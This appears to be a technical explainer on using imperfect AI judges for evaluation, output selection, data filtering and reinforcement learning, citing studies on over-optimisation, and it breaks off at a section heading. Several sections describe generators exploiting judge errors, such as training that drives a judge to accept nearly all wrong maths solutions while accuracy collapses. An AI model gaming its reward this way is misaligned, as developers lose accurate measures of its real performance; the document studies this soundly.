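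The theorem also applies to cheap human labels. If crowdworkers are less accurate than the generator, adding their verdicts to the experts' labels helps at most as much as doubling the number of expert labels.

The result applies to unbiased estimates of a single success rate from labels on a random sample. The general proof covers only yes-or-no verdicts, though the team also derives the limit of two for prediction-powered inference with graded scores. The most important assumption is that the judge is no more accurate than the generator. This can fail when judging is much easier than doing the task, or when developers have enough data to train a specialised judge. If the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the generator, each label could be worth up to eight labels used without a judge. Choosing the labelled sample more carefully can also help, but in the team's experiments the gain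 rarely exceeded a factor of two for the strongest models.

In those experiments, which used MMLU and a chatbot test called MT-Bench, judges that gave yes-or-no verdicts stayed below the factor of two even for some generators weaker than themselves. The exception was leading models judging the far weaker Llama-2 7B. The models are now old, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the generator.

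Li found that a judge saves even fewer labels when the developer compares two versions. Successive versions succeed and fail on many of the same tasks, and only the tasks where their results differ contribute to the comparison. On SWE-bench, judge verdicts could multiply the value of the labels by about 1.13 for estimating one version's success rate, but by only 1.08 for estimating the difference between two versions. With 80 tasks checked by running the tests, adding the judge narrowed the 95% confidence interval for the difference from 14.9 points to 14.2.

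Li also estimated how many tasks a developer would need to label for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point improvement between two versions, if their results differ on a quarter of the tasks. The calculation assumes that the judge has a correlation of 0.46 with the true differences, the typical value in a set of web tasks labelled by experts. For a fixed set of 300 tasks, the developer would need to label both versions' results on about 217 tasks without the judge and 202 with it. To show that the improvement also holds for future tasks, the developer would need to label about 778 tasks without the judge and 613 with it.

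## Selecting outputs and filtering data with an imperfect judge

When a judge selects outputs or filters training data, the generator stays fixed, so the result depends on how many of the chosen outputs are good.

### The share of accepted outputs that are good

Take again a generator whose outputs are good 30% of the time and a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2. Out of 1,000 outputs, the judge accepts 270 of the 300 good ones and 140 of the 700 bad ones. Of the 410 accepted outputs, 270 are good, or 66%. In general, if a share $p$ of the outputs is good,

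$$\text{share of accepted outputs that are good} = \frac{\text{TPR} \cdot p}{\text{TPR} \cdot p + \text{FPR} \cdot (1-p)}$$

The judge more than doubles the share of good outputs, but a third of the outputs it accepts are still bad. Halving the FPR to 0.1 would raise the share of good outputs among those accepted to 79%. Increasing the TPR to 1 would raise it only to 68%, because the judge already accepts nearly all the good outputs.

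### Sampling until an output passes

A developer can have the generator keep trying until the judge accepts something. If every task is equally hard, the accepted output is good 66% of the time, whether it came on the first try or the fiftieth. More tries only make it less likely that nothing passes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact formula. If $a$ is the chance that an output is both good and accepted, and $s$ is the chance that it is accepted at all, the chance of ending up with a good output after at most $N$ tries is

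$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

In the example, $a$ is 0.27 and $s$ is 0.41:

| Tries allowed | At least one good output exists | Developer ends up with a good output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% |
| 2 | 51% | 43% |
| 5 | 83% | 61% |
| 10 | 97% | 66% |
| 50 | 100% | 66% |

With a single attempt, using a judge lowers the success rate, because the judge rejects some good outputs and there is no other attempt to replace them. Iyengar also found this with a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, where filtering a single attempt through a judge at a fixed threshold lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%. Iyengar's planning method, which estimates error rates from a small labelled sample, used no judge for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

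The limit is lower when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the generator succeeds 55% of the time on half of the tasks and 5% on the other half, for an average of 30%. Among outputs accepted on the first try, 66% are good. With unlimited tries, every task ends with an accepted output, and 85% of these are good on the easy tasks but only 19% on the hard ones. The overall share of good outputs falls to 52% because the extra tries go mostly to hard tasks, where most accepted outputs are bad.

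Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this effect in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, with unit tests rather than a learned judge as the imperfect checker. Models wrote solutions to the short programming tasks in HumanEval until one passed the benchmark's own tests. HumanEval+, a much larger set of tests, served as the gold standard. One task asked for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A solution that turned decimals into whole numbers passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

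The more tries the team allowed, the more often a model ended up with a wrong solution that passed. If wrong solutions carry no penalty, more tries can still only help. But when the team set the penalty for a wrong solution at four times the reward for a right one, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models compared, even without counting the computing used. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero.

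Weaker models' passing solutions were wrong more often, so some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o however many tries they had. This is consistent with Li's finding that judges accept more of the failures of better agents, because a strong model produces far fewer wrong solutions. Iyengar found the same pattern as Li on HumanEval, where the tests passed 1.5% of Vicuna-7B's wrong solutions and 31% of GPT-4o's. If the tests pass every right solution, a model that solves 10% of tasks, with an FPR of 1.5%, would be right in 88% of its passing solutions, while a model that solves 90%, with an FPR of 31%, would be right in 97%.

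When a judge gives scores, the developer can set a different passing threshold for each generator. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, 16 of 19 reward models passed more of the wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from an 8-billion-parameter one. Iyengar then set each threshold so that 90% of each generator's right answers passed. With those thresholds, only 9 of the 19 passed more of the larger model's wrong answers, about what chance would give.

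### Picking the highest score

In best-of-N selection, the score an output needs to win rises with N instead of staying at a fixed threshold. The winner among 100 outputs typically comes from the top 1% of scores, and the winner among 10,000 from the top 0.01%. The share of good outputs among the very highest scores can be higher or lower than the 66% among all outputs the judge would accept. Iyengar proves that the success rate approaches this share as N grows.

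A larger N helps if most of the highest-scoring outputs are good, but it also makes the sample more likely to include a bad output that the judge scores too highly. Suppose one output in 1,000 is bad but exploits a fault in the judge and scores higher than any good output. The chance of drawing at least one of these, and therefore selecting a bad output, is about 1% when N is 10, 10% when N is 100 and 63% when N is 1,000.

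Cobbe and colleagues saw such a decline in 2021, when their 6-billion-parameter verifier chose among solutions to school mathematics problems. Accuracy improved up to 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall. They suggested that the search was finding wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. Letting several of the top-ranked solutions vote on the final answer helped. The best number of voters was three to five with 100 solutions and about 30 with 3,200. A single overrated solution cannot win such a vote unless others reach the same wrong answer. Gao and colleagues later fitted scaling laws to this kind of decline. Wu's judges, trained with half of their labels reversed, failed differently, because their top scores carried no information.

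A judge's top scores are more reliable in some subjects than in others. Iyengar used public data in which a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model had answered each question 100 times. Weaver is a system that combines many weak judges into one score. On MATH-500, its highest-scoring answer was right 86–93% of the time with 4 to 64 candidates, compared with about 81% for a random pick among answers that a prompted judge had accepted. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Weaver's top choice was right about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for a single prompted judge.

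Asking more judges doesn't always help either. Iyengar compared a single verdict, drawn from a pool of eight prompted judges, with the majority of nine such verdicts. On MATH-500, the majority accepted 95.5% of right answers, up from 93.1% for a single verdict, but also 53.4% of wrong answers, up from 50.7%. Wrong acceptances grew by a larger factor, so accepted answers were no more likely to be right. A third of the wrong answers convinced at least six of the eight judges, so a vote rarely rejected them. On GPQA, the judges shared fewer mistakes, and the majority raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points with 64 candidates.

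Selection can also miss good answers. When Llama 3 8B attempted competition problems up to 10,000 times each, it produced at least one right answer for 98% of them, but its most common answer was right for only about 43%. Llama 3 8B is an old model, and a current one would start from a higher success rate. Even a perfect judge can select a good output only if the generator produces one. All 175 submitted systems that Iyengar examined failed on the same 26 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) reviews theoretical work that also finds best-of-N may stop improving when the generator is unlikely to produce good outputs.

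### Filtering the next model's training data

A developer who filters training data can discard most of a generator's outputs, because it is easy to generate more. The danger is that the next model will learn from the bad examples the filter misses. Models that train repeatedly on unfiltered generated data tend to get worse, which researchers call model collapse.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how good a filter has to be to prevent this in a simple case. The generator gives yes-or-no labels to examples, the judge discards some of them, and a new classifier trains on the rest. With unlimited data, the new classifier becomes perfectly accurate if

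$$\text{TPR} \cdot p > \text{FPR} \cdot (1-p)$$

This means more than half of the accepted labels are right. If fewer than half are right, the classifier learns the opposite of the truth. A judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2 meets the condition as long as the generator is right more than 18% of the time. If the generator is right 30% of the time, a judge with the same TPR needs an FPR below 0.39.

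The requirement is low because the theory assumes that wrong labels behave like random noise, as Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. Errors that cluster on one kind of example, such as those of the labellers who favoured long replies, would violate this assumption.

Feng and colleagues then tested filters on a task with exact answers. They trained a generator model on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices. Its answers were within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. A new model trained on 10 million of its unfiltered answers did worse than the generator, while a perfect filter nearly doubled the accuracy. The team also tried filters that kept every right answer and a fixed share of the wrong ones. With 10 million examples, the new model beat the generator as long as the filter kept fewer than roughly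 54% of the wrong answers.

The limit should have been about 25% according to the formula. At the measured limit, only about a third of the accepted answers were right. The theory was probably too strict here because many wrong answers were nearly right, whereas a wrong yes-or-no label is the opposite of the right one. About two-thirds of the generator's answers were within 2% of the truth.

In a second experiment, Llama 2 7B was trained on an eighth of a dataset and then wrote news summaries. Different filters chose which of these summaries a new copy would be trained on. One filter kept the summaries that were most predictable to Llama 2 itself, and the resulting model outperformed the generator. Another kept those most predictable to Llama 3, which wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but this filter worked no better than random selection. So a stronger generator is not always a better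 filter, although neither model was asked to judge quality.

The best filter kept the eighth of the generated summaries that scored highest on ROUGE, which measures word overlap. A model trained on that eighth was better than one trained on all the human-written summaries. But the team also used ROUGE to test the models, so the filter selected for the same measure as the test.

### Repeated rounds of filtering

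A developer can repeat the cycle, so that each new model generates the data for the next. Yi and colleagues studied this in linear regression, where a model is a list of numbers to estimate. Their judge has its own estimate of those numbers and accepts examples consistent with it. They proved that, if the amount of accepted data keeps growing, the model converges to the judge's estimate, wherever it started. A stricter judge speeds up convergence but does not change the final result.

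Suppose the true value is 10, the judge estimates it as 11 and the first model estimates it as 7. If each round closes a fifth of the remaining gap between the model's estimate and the judge's, the model reaches 9.95 after six rounds. It then moves past the true value and reaches 10.95 after twenty. A developer who saw only the first six rounds would conclude that filtering works and continue. A model that started closer to the truth than the judge is would end up worse than it began.

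Early gains leveled off in experiments with handwritten digits. A generator learned from 500 real images, then trained for 40 rounds on its own output. In each round, a judge kept the most realistic 10% of the generated images for each digit. With a judge trained on 60,000 real images, the generator's error score fell to 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained directly on all of those images. Judges trained on fewer images produced smaller gains that stopped early or reversed. Without a judge, the images deteriorated badly. The strong judge's selections carried information from the 60,000 real images, so the generator did not improve from its own data alone.

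Even with a perfect judge, stricter filtering can give worse results. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, analysed a judge that knows the true answer and accepts anything within a set distance of it. A tighter limit makes the accepted answers more accurate but leaves fewer of them. It also tends to select examples that the model already handles well, from which it learns little. When training updated only some of the model's parameters, the error first fell and then rose as the limit tightened. Moderate randomness in the generated answers helped, because the judge could then keep some that were closer to the truth than the model's own prediction. These results are also for linear regression, so they suggest effects to look for in language models but don't predict their size.

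Filtering can also reduce the diversity of the data. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) considers organisations that have little data and select synthetic examples using only their own isolated collections. This selection removes diversity that later rounds need, so the filter itself can cause model collapse.

### What quality filters remove besides bad text

The clearest measurements of what a filter removes come from classifiers that developers use to choose web pages for pretraining. These classifiers judged text written by people, not a generator's outputs, but they are trained like other judges, so the results show how a filter can reproduce the standard of good writing used to label its training data.

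OpenAI trained a filter for GPT-3 to tell trusted sources from random web pages. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt it from the published description. Text from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and websites popular on Reddit counted as good, and a random sample of the web counted as bad, without anyone judging the individual pages. The researchers then ran the filter on 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 American high schools.

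The filter gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools and from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas, but each factor had a small effect. For example, when local home values were twice as high, the average score was one percentage point higher, after allowing for the other factors. Together, the factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Topic and style mattered more for individual articles. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those that used "I" or "you" scored five points lower than those that didn't.

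These preferences might be justified if the favoured articles were better written, so the team compared the filter's scores with other standards of quality. News articles from unreliable outlets scored as high as those from reliable ones. In 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the essay question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' grade did. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction. The filter had learned to detect resemblance to its trusted sources rather than accuracy or skill.

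The school comparison cannot fully separate style from content. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) separates them by having a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information. It tested FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which learned to score educational value from a Llama model's labels. Rewriting raised the average score from 1.19 to 1.49 on a scale of 0 to 5, and moved 6–7% of pages from rejection to acceptance. Some of the rewritten pages may really have been clearer.

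The labels seem to be part of the cause. On a sample of 100 pages, human annotators' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama's. But the team chose the pages where rewriting had changed the classifier's score the most, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages. Also, a labeller that scores every page too high by the same amount would not, by itself, teach the classifier to prefer one style.

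Filters can remove some varieties of a language more than others. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched pretraining datasets for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar. Most of the 16 filters they tested were more likely to keep mainstream white English. An automatic detector found African American Language in about 0.03% of documents in FineWeb, a large web dataset, but in only 0.0009% of those in FineWeb-Edu, its educational subset. Part of this drop is expected, because the filter selects educational pages and discards everyday conversation. The detector was also unreliable. Speakers of the variety checked a sample of texts it had flagged in another dataset and found features of African American Language in fewer than half.

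Filters with such faults can still improve the models trained on their selections. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes a classifier whose good examples came from OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and answers. The good examples were shorter than the web pages used as bad examples, so the classifier learned to prefer short text. The rebuilt GPT-3 filter instead favored long text, scoring opinion pieces nine points higher for each doubling of their length. According to the paper, quality filters help mainly by removing the worst text, even though the text they keep does not closely resemble their good examples.

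## Training a generator against an imperfect judge

Selecting and filtering outputs leave the generator as it is, so a fault in the judge matters only when the generator happens to produce an output that triggers it. With reinforcement learning, each time the judge overrates an output, training changes the generator to produce similar outputs more often.

### One step of training

For each prompt, the generator writes a batch of outputs and the judge scores them. The training algorithm subtracts the batch's average score from each output's score to get that output's advantage. It then adjusts the generator's weights so that outputs with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage become less likely. The adjusted generator writes the next batch, and the cycle repeats for hundreds of steps or more, usually with the judge unchanged.

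Suppose a judge scores four answers to a question 2, 1, 1 and 0. The average is 1, so the advantages are 1, 0, 0 and −1, and training makes the first answer more likely. If the judge gave that answer its extra point for sounding confident, and it is no more accurate than the next two, training reinforces the confident tone. The next batch will probably contain more answers that sound confident, and the judge will overrate those too.

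### KL divergence and the penalty on it

To measure how far training has moved the generator, researchers use the KL divergence. If the starting generator gives output $y$ the probability $\pi_0(y)$ and the trained one gives it $\pi(y)$, then

$$\text{KL} = \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and is zero if the generator hasn't changed. A generator that used to choose evenly between two answers and now picks one of them 90% of the time has moved 0.37 nats. One that now always gives an answer it used to give 1% of the time has moved ln 100, or 4.6 nats. The sum over every possible text is too large to compute, so training algorithms estimate it from sampled outputs.

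Developers often subtract a penalty for this movement from the judge's score. With $r(y)$ for the score and $b$ for the weight on the penalty, training then maximises

$$\text{average of } r(y) - b \cdot \text{KL}$$

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the generator close to the kind of output on which the judge is accurate. The penalty also keeps the generator from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The algorithm subtracts $b \ln(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ from each output's score. If $b$ is 0.5 and an output has become ten times as likely as it was at the start, its score falls by 1.15 points.

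At the best possible solution, moving probability from one output to another brings no gain, so the score minus the deduction must be the same for every output. Solving for the probability gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/b}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Physicists know this as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and control theorists had derived similar results by 2007. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers working on language models largely rediscovered it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as an update of beliefs, in which the starting generator supplies the prior probabilities and the scores supply the evidence. On that reading, a judge's error is false evidence that an output is good.

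The formula also gives the cost of an error. If the judge overrates an output by 2 points and $b$ is 0.5, the output's odds grow by an extra factor of $e^{2/0.5} = e^4$, or about 55. Suppose that all outputs are equally good, but that the judge gives 2 extra points to a kind of output that makes up 1% of what the generator writes:

| Weight on the penalty, $b$ | Factor by which the odds grow | Share of outputs of this kind after training |
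|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 1 | 7.4 | 6.9% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 36% |
| 0.25 | 2,981 | 97% |

A heavier penalty limits the damage and the benefit equally, because an output that really is 2 points better gains by the same factor as one the judge overrates by 2 points.

Rafailov and colleagues also solved the formula for the score, which gives $r(y) = b \ln(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ plus a constant. The constant cancels when the Bradley-Terry model compares two outputs. Developers can therefore fit the generator to labelled pairs without training a separate judge, in which case wrong labels affect the generator directly.

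A judge with a low average error can cause large errors in training. Suppose 0.1% of the judge's training data is bad answers in an unusual style, and the judge overrates them by 2 points. This adds only 0.002 points to its average error, but training can multiply the odds of such answers by 55. In a LessWrong post summarising a paper for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Lukas describes proofs that many realistic datasets allow such failures, with or without a penalty.

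In some cases, no dataset can rule out a judge that has a low average error but gives top scores to some bad answers. Suppose a developer accepts any judge whose average error is at most 1% of the range of possible scores, and that there are 100 non-overlapping ways to answer badly. At least one of them makes up no more than 1% of the data, so a judge could give every answer of that kind the top score and still pass. These worst-case proofs show that a judge with a low average error could ruin the generator, but not that ordinary training is likely to produce such a judge.

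### The first measurements of over-optimisation

OpenAI had seen over-optimisation in its summarisers in 2020, but measuring it carefully would have required many human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labellers with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they treated as the gold standard. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the one it scored higher. The team trained judges with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter generator against each judge, using reinforcement learning or best-of-N selection, and scored the results with the gold-standard model.

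Every label in this design is correct by the gold model's standard, so any over-optimisation comes from what the judges failed to learn from those labels.

The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the judge's own score kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

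Here $\alpha$ reflects how quickly the gold score rises early on, and $\beta$ how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. Both depend on the judge and take different values in the two formulas. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gain from best-of-N peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$ and falls to zero at $d = 5$. The peak is at a KL divergence of 6.25 nats. Best-of-N has a KL divergence of $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, so this corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 outputs. Halving $\beta$ would double the peak gain and move the peak to 25 nats.

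The team chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, about 6 nats. The formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 candidates, about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Larger judges withstood more optimisation. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was about the same for judges of every size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as size increased. More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons, because judges trained on fewer did little better than chance. Using four times as many labels improved the gold score, but training four times on the same labels did not.

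A 6-billion-parameter generator gained less from training than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between the judge's score and the gold score was almost the same for both. The team tested only two sizes.

The KL penalty did not improve generators' gold scores at any given distance from the starting model. It only limited how far they moved, as stopping early would have done. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

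KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning produced a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain in gold score, partly because some changes to a generator have nothing to do with the reward. At equal judge scores, the two methods' curves looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

Random noise in the judge's scores would not normally explain the fall. If a judge's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions, the expected gain in true quality is a fixed share of the gain in score:

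$$\frac{\text{variance of true quality}}{\text{variance of true quality} + \text{variance of the noise}}$$

With equal variances, each 2 points gained on the judge's scale bring 1 point of real improvement, and progress never reverses. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the reversal to outputs unlike those in the judge's training data. For example, longer answers may be better within the range of lengths the labels cover, but not far beyond it.

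All of these results come from one set of prompts and one family of models, GPT-3. The judges and the gold model both belong to that family, so they may share mistakes that a person would have noticed. The design also leaves out the difference between what labellers choose and what people want, which is a further source of over-optimisation in real training.

Overoptimization also occurs when a generator is trained without a separate judge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement-learning formula to generators fitted directly to labelled pairs, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. The formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic function of the KL divergence.

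### How much more labels can help

Gao and colleagues found no equally simple rule for the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one by treating training as a search for the best output in a large pool. They proved that the gain $\Delta$, the amount by which training raises the average true quality of the outputs, is at most

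$$\Delta \le s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of true quality across the pool, $K$ is the largest KL divergence the developer allows, $M$ is the number of labelled comparisons, and $p$ is the chance that any one output in the pool would be a possible answer to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms in the braces sets the limit.

If $s$ and $p$ are both 1 and $K$ is large enough not to matter, the gain can be at most about 4.5 with 10,000 labels and 5.4 with 1,000,000, so a hundred times as many labels raise the limit by only a fifth. If $p$ is 0.01, it takes a million labels to reach the limit that 10,000 give when $p$ is 1. If the developer allows only 5 nats of movement, the limit is 3.2 with either 10,000 or 1,000,000 labels.

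The logarithm comes from counting the labeled outputs. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ outputs, and the labels give no information about the rest, which are on average no better than what the starting generator produces. For a given prompt, the developer can do no better than find the best of about $2pM$ outputs. The best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. For a normal distribution, the best of 100 draws is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is 3.9. The other term arises because moving $K$ nats lets a generator concentrate on roughly the best one in $e^K$ of its outputs, which for 5 nats is one in 148.

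These arguments suggest that the allowed KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of labels. A tighter limit would prevent the generator from using all the information in the labels, while a looser one would risk over-optimisation.

The proof assumes that true quality is normally distributed and independent across outputs. It also assumes that the starting generator chooses without regard to quality, and that the developer picks which pairs to label before knowing how good the outputs are or which prompts will come. Independence is the least realistic assumption. A judge that learns from one comparison that an evasive answer is bad will mark down other evasive answers, and $p$ represents this generalisation only crudely.

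Random label errors that follow the Bradley-Terry model do not change the upper limit. Even with such errors, Aouad and colleagues construct a set of comparisons and a judge that come within a factor of about 1.4 of that limit when $K$ and $M$ are large.

They then checked the predicted growth with real models. They trained judges with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For each judge, they measured the highest gold score that best-of-N reached on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. For the smallest judge, a curve based on $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for one based on $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line.

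A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well for that judge, at 99.0%, and slightly better than $\sqrt{\ln M}$ when random error changed a third of the labels. For the two larger judges, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fitted significantly better when the labels were clean, though by small margins. Each curve had two adjustable constants, so the experiment tests the shape of the growth but not the numerical limit. The experiment used no reinforcement learning. Outputs were selected from fixed sets or reweighted using the formula for the optimum, so the results don't show what happens as a generator is trained toward that optimum.

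### Judges for school mathematics

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained generators and found that they improved little or not at all, so there was little or no gain to lose. The generators were small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on the school mathematics problems that Cobbe and colleagues had published. The judges were general-purpose models that had not been trained on labels for this task. Each judge saw a problem and a proposed solution, without the reference answer, and assessed whether the final answer was correct. The score came from the probabilities the judge gave to "Yes" and "No". Wang used no KL penalty.

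The table shows the 0.5-billion-parameter generator after 150 steps of training with each of seven judges. The generator solved 33% of the 200 test problems before training. The second column gives the chance that the judge initially scored a random correct solution above a random wrong one.

| Judge | Ranks correct above wrong | Solutions accepted before training | Solutions accepted after training | Accuracy after training |
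|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89% | 47% | 58% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 84% | 57% | 91% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 60% | 88% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 83% | 59% | 94% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76% | 60% | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 76% | 62% | 100% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 74% | 68% | 100% | 9% |

The larger generator's average accuracy started at 61%, ended near that level with the two stronger Qwen2.5 judges, and fell to between 43% and 47% with the others. Average accuracy never rose more than four percentage points above its starting level during training in any of the 12 pairings of generator and judge.

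Most of the wrong solutions that Wang examined were fluent but contained an arithmetic slip or a mistake in setting up the problem. In one problem, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The generator worked out each number correctly but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the strongest judge accepted it. With that judge and the smaller generator, the false positive rate rose from 16% at the start of training to 47% late in training. With Qwen2.5 1.5B as the judge, it rose from 45% to 99%. A developer who relied on the rates measured before training would have badly overestimated the success of the trained generators.

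Accuracy on the training samples could also have misled a developer, because it rose in 11 of the 12 pairings. During training, the generator picks each word at random according to its probabilities, but in the test it always picks the most likely word. In the four pairings that Wang checked, training had mainly made the random samples more like the answers that were already most likely. With Qwen2.5 3B as the judge, the larger generator's accuracy rose by 23 percentage points on random samples but by only 3.5 points when it always picked the most likely word, and the smaller rise could be due to chance.

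Wang repeated the training with correct rewards to test whether the judges' scores had caused these results. The larger generator's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points on 500 test problems, so the judges' scores had kept it from improving. The smaller generator gained 2.2 points, which could be chance, so the training method may have been too weak to improve it with any reward. But its accuracy did not collapse, so the judges' scores must have caused the earlier falls to 2% and 9%.

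Wang also tested what determines how quickly and how badly a judge is fooled. Two comparisons planned in advance contradicted some researchers' expectation that the gap in ability between judge and generator matters most. In one, the judge in the pairing with the wider gap was fooled 3.5 times sooner. Across the 12 pairings, judges that initially ranked solutions better were fooled less badly (a correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.30 for the gap). But 12 pairings are too few to show that the judge's own skill matters more than the gap. The experiment also provides little evidence about judges that are weaker than the generator they train, because the one judge smaller than its generator came from a different model family and was about equally good at the problems.

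Training a judge for the task does not guarantee better protection. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), one judge trained as a verifier was exploited more often than the less accurate model it was built from. The paper, which also tested other trained verifiers, found that generators first exploited the error with the highest product of how often they produced it and how often the judge accepted it.

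### Errors that do no harm and errors that help

If an error's effect depends on how often the generator triggers it, some errors should hardly matter. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, proved this for a simplified generator and showed that some errors even speed up learning. In the simplest version, each output has its own adjustable weight, and training changes it at a rate of

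$$\text{pull on } y = \pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - \text{average score}\bigr)$$

A common output that scores slightly above average can therefore attract more probability than a rare one that scores far above it.

One of their simulations has a best output with a true quality of 1, a mediocre output with 0.8 and many bad outputs with −1. Suppose the generator starts with the probabilities below, which give an average true quality of −0.62. The last column shows what happens if the judge wrongly scores the mediocre output −1.

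| Output | Starting probability | True quality | Pull with correct scores | Pull with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1% | 1 | +0.016 | +0.020 |
| Mediocre | 20% | 0.8 | +0.284 | −0.004 |
| Each of 79 bad outputs | 1% | −1 | −0.004 | −0.0002 |

With correct scores, the pull on the mediocre output is more than 17 times as strong as the pull on the best one, so the mediocre output becomes more common and the best one even rarer at first. Once nearly every output is mediocre, the average score is close to 0.8. The best output is then only 0.2 points above average and hardly ever appears, so learning almost stops. With the error, only the best output has a positive pull, and the generator moves straight towards it. Shang and colleagues proved that the error can save an arbitrarily long time if the best output is rare enough at the start.

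The delay depends on how similar the outputs are. If the best output shares many features with the mediocre one, learning the mediocre one can help the generator reach the best, so the error may bring no benefit.

Other errors have almost no effect. If the judge gives one of the bad outputs −0.7 instead of −1, the score is still below average and training still makes the output rarer. Even a large error on a very rare output has little effect, because the pull is proportional to the output's probability. At a probability of one in a million, an output 2 points above average has a pull of only 0.000002. This is consistent with the factor of 55 from the formula for the optimum, because that formula describes where training with a penalty ends up, while Shang and colleagues consider a limited period of training. The longer the training, the rarer an output has to be for their guarantee to hold.

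The familiar harmful error is to score a bad output above the best one, since the generator may then settle on the bad output. A smaller error can also do harm. If a bad output is common at the start of training and the judge gives it 0.8, the generator will shift probability toward it, just as it did toward the mediocre output. The best output still has the highest score, so the generator might find it with unlimited training, but real training may end long before that.

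Ordinary pairwise accuracy counts all of these errors equally. Shang and colleagues therefore proposed a measure that ignores a wrong ranking if every rejected output scores below the generator's average. They tested it by training four small language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model as the gold standard. The new measure usually predicted the resulting improvement better than ordinary accuracy did. But its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so it is a weak guide to choosing a judge. Giving more weight to outputs that the generator was likely to produce did not consistently help.

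The theory gave a clearer result for partial credit. The team trained Qwen3-1.7B to obey two instructions at once, such as starting the reply with a verb. One version of the reward gave half a point for each instruction obeyed, and the other gave one point only if the reply obeyed both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, partial credit sometimes taught the generator only that one, while the stricter reward taught it both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. In other cases with one easy and one hard instruction, partial credit succeeded and the stricter reward failed, so the starting probabilities alone do not determine which reward works better.

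### Accurate judges that teach slowly

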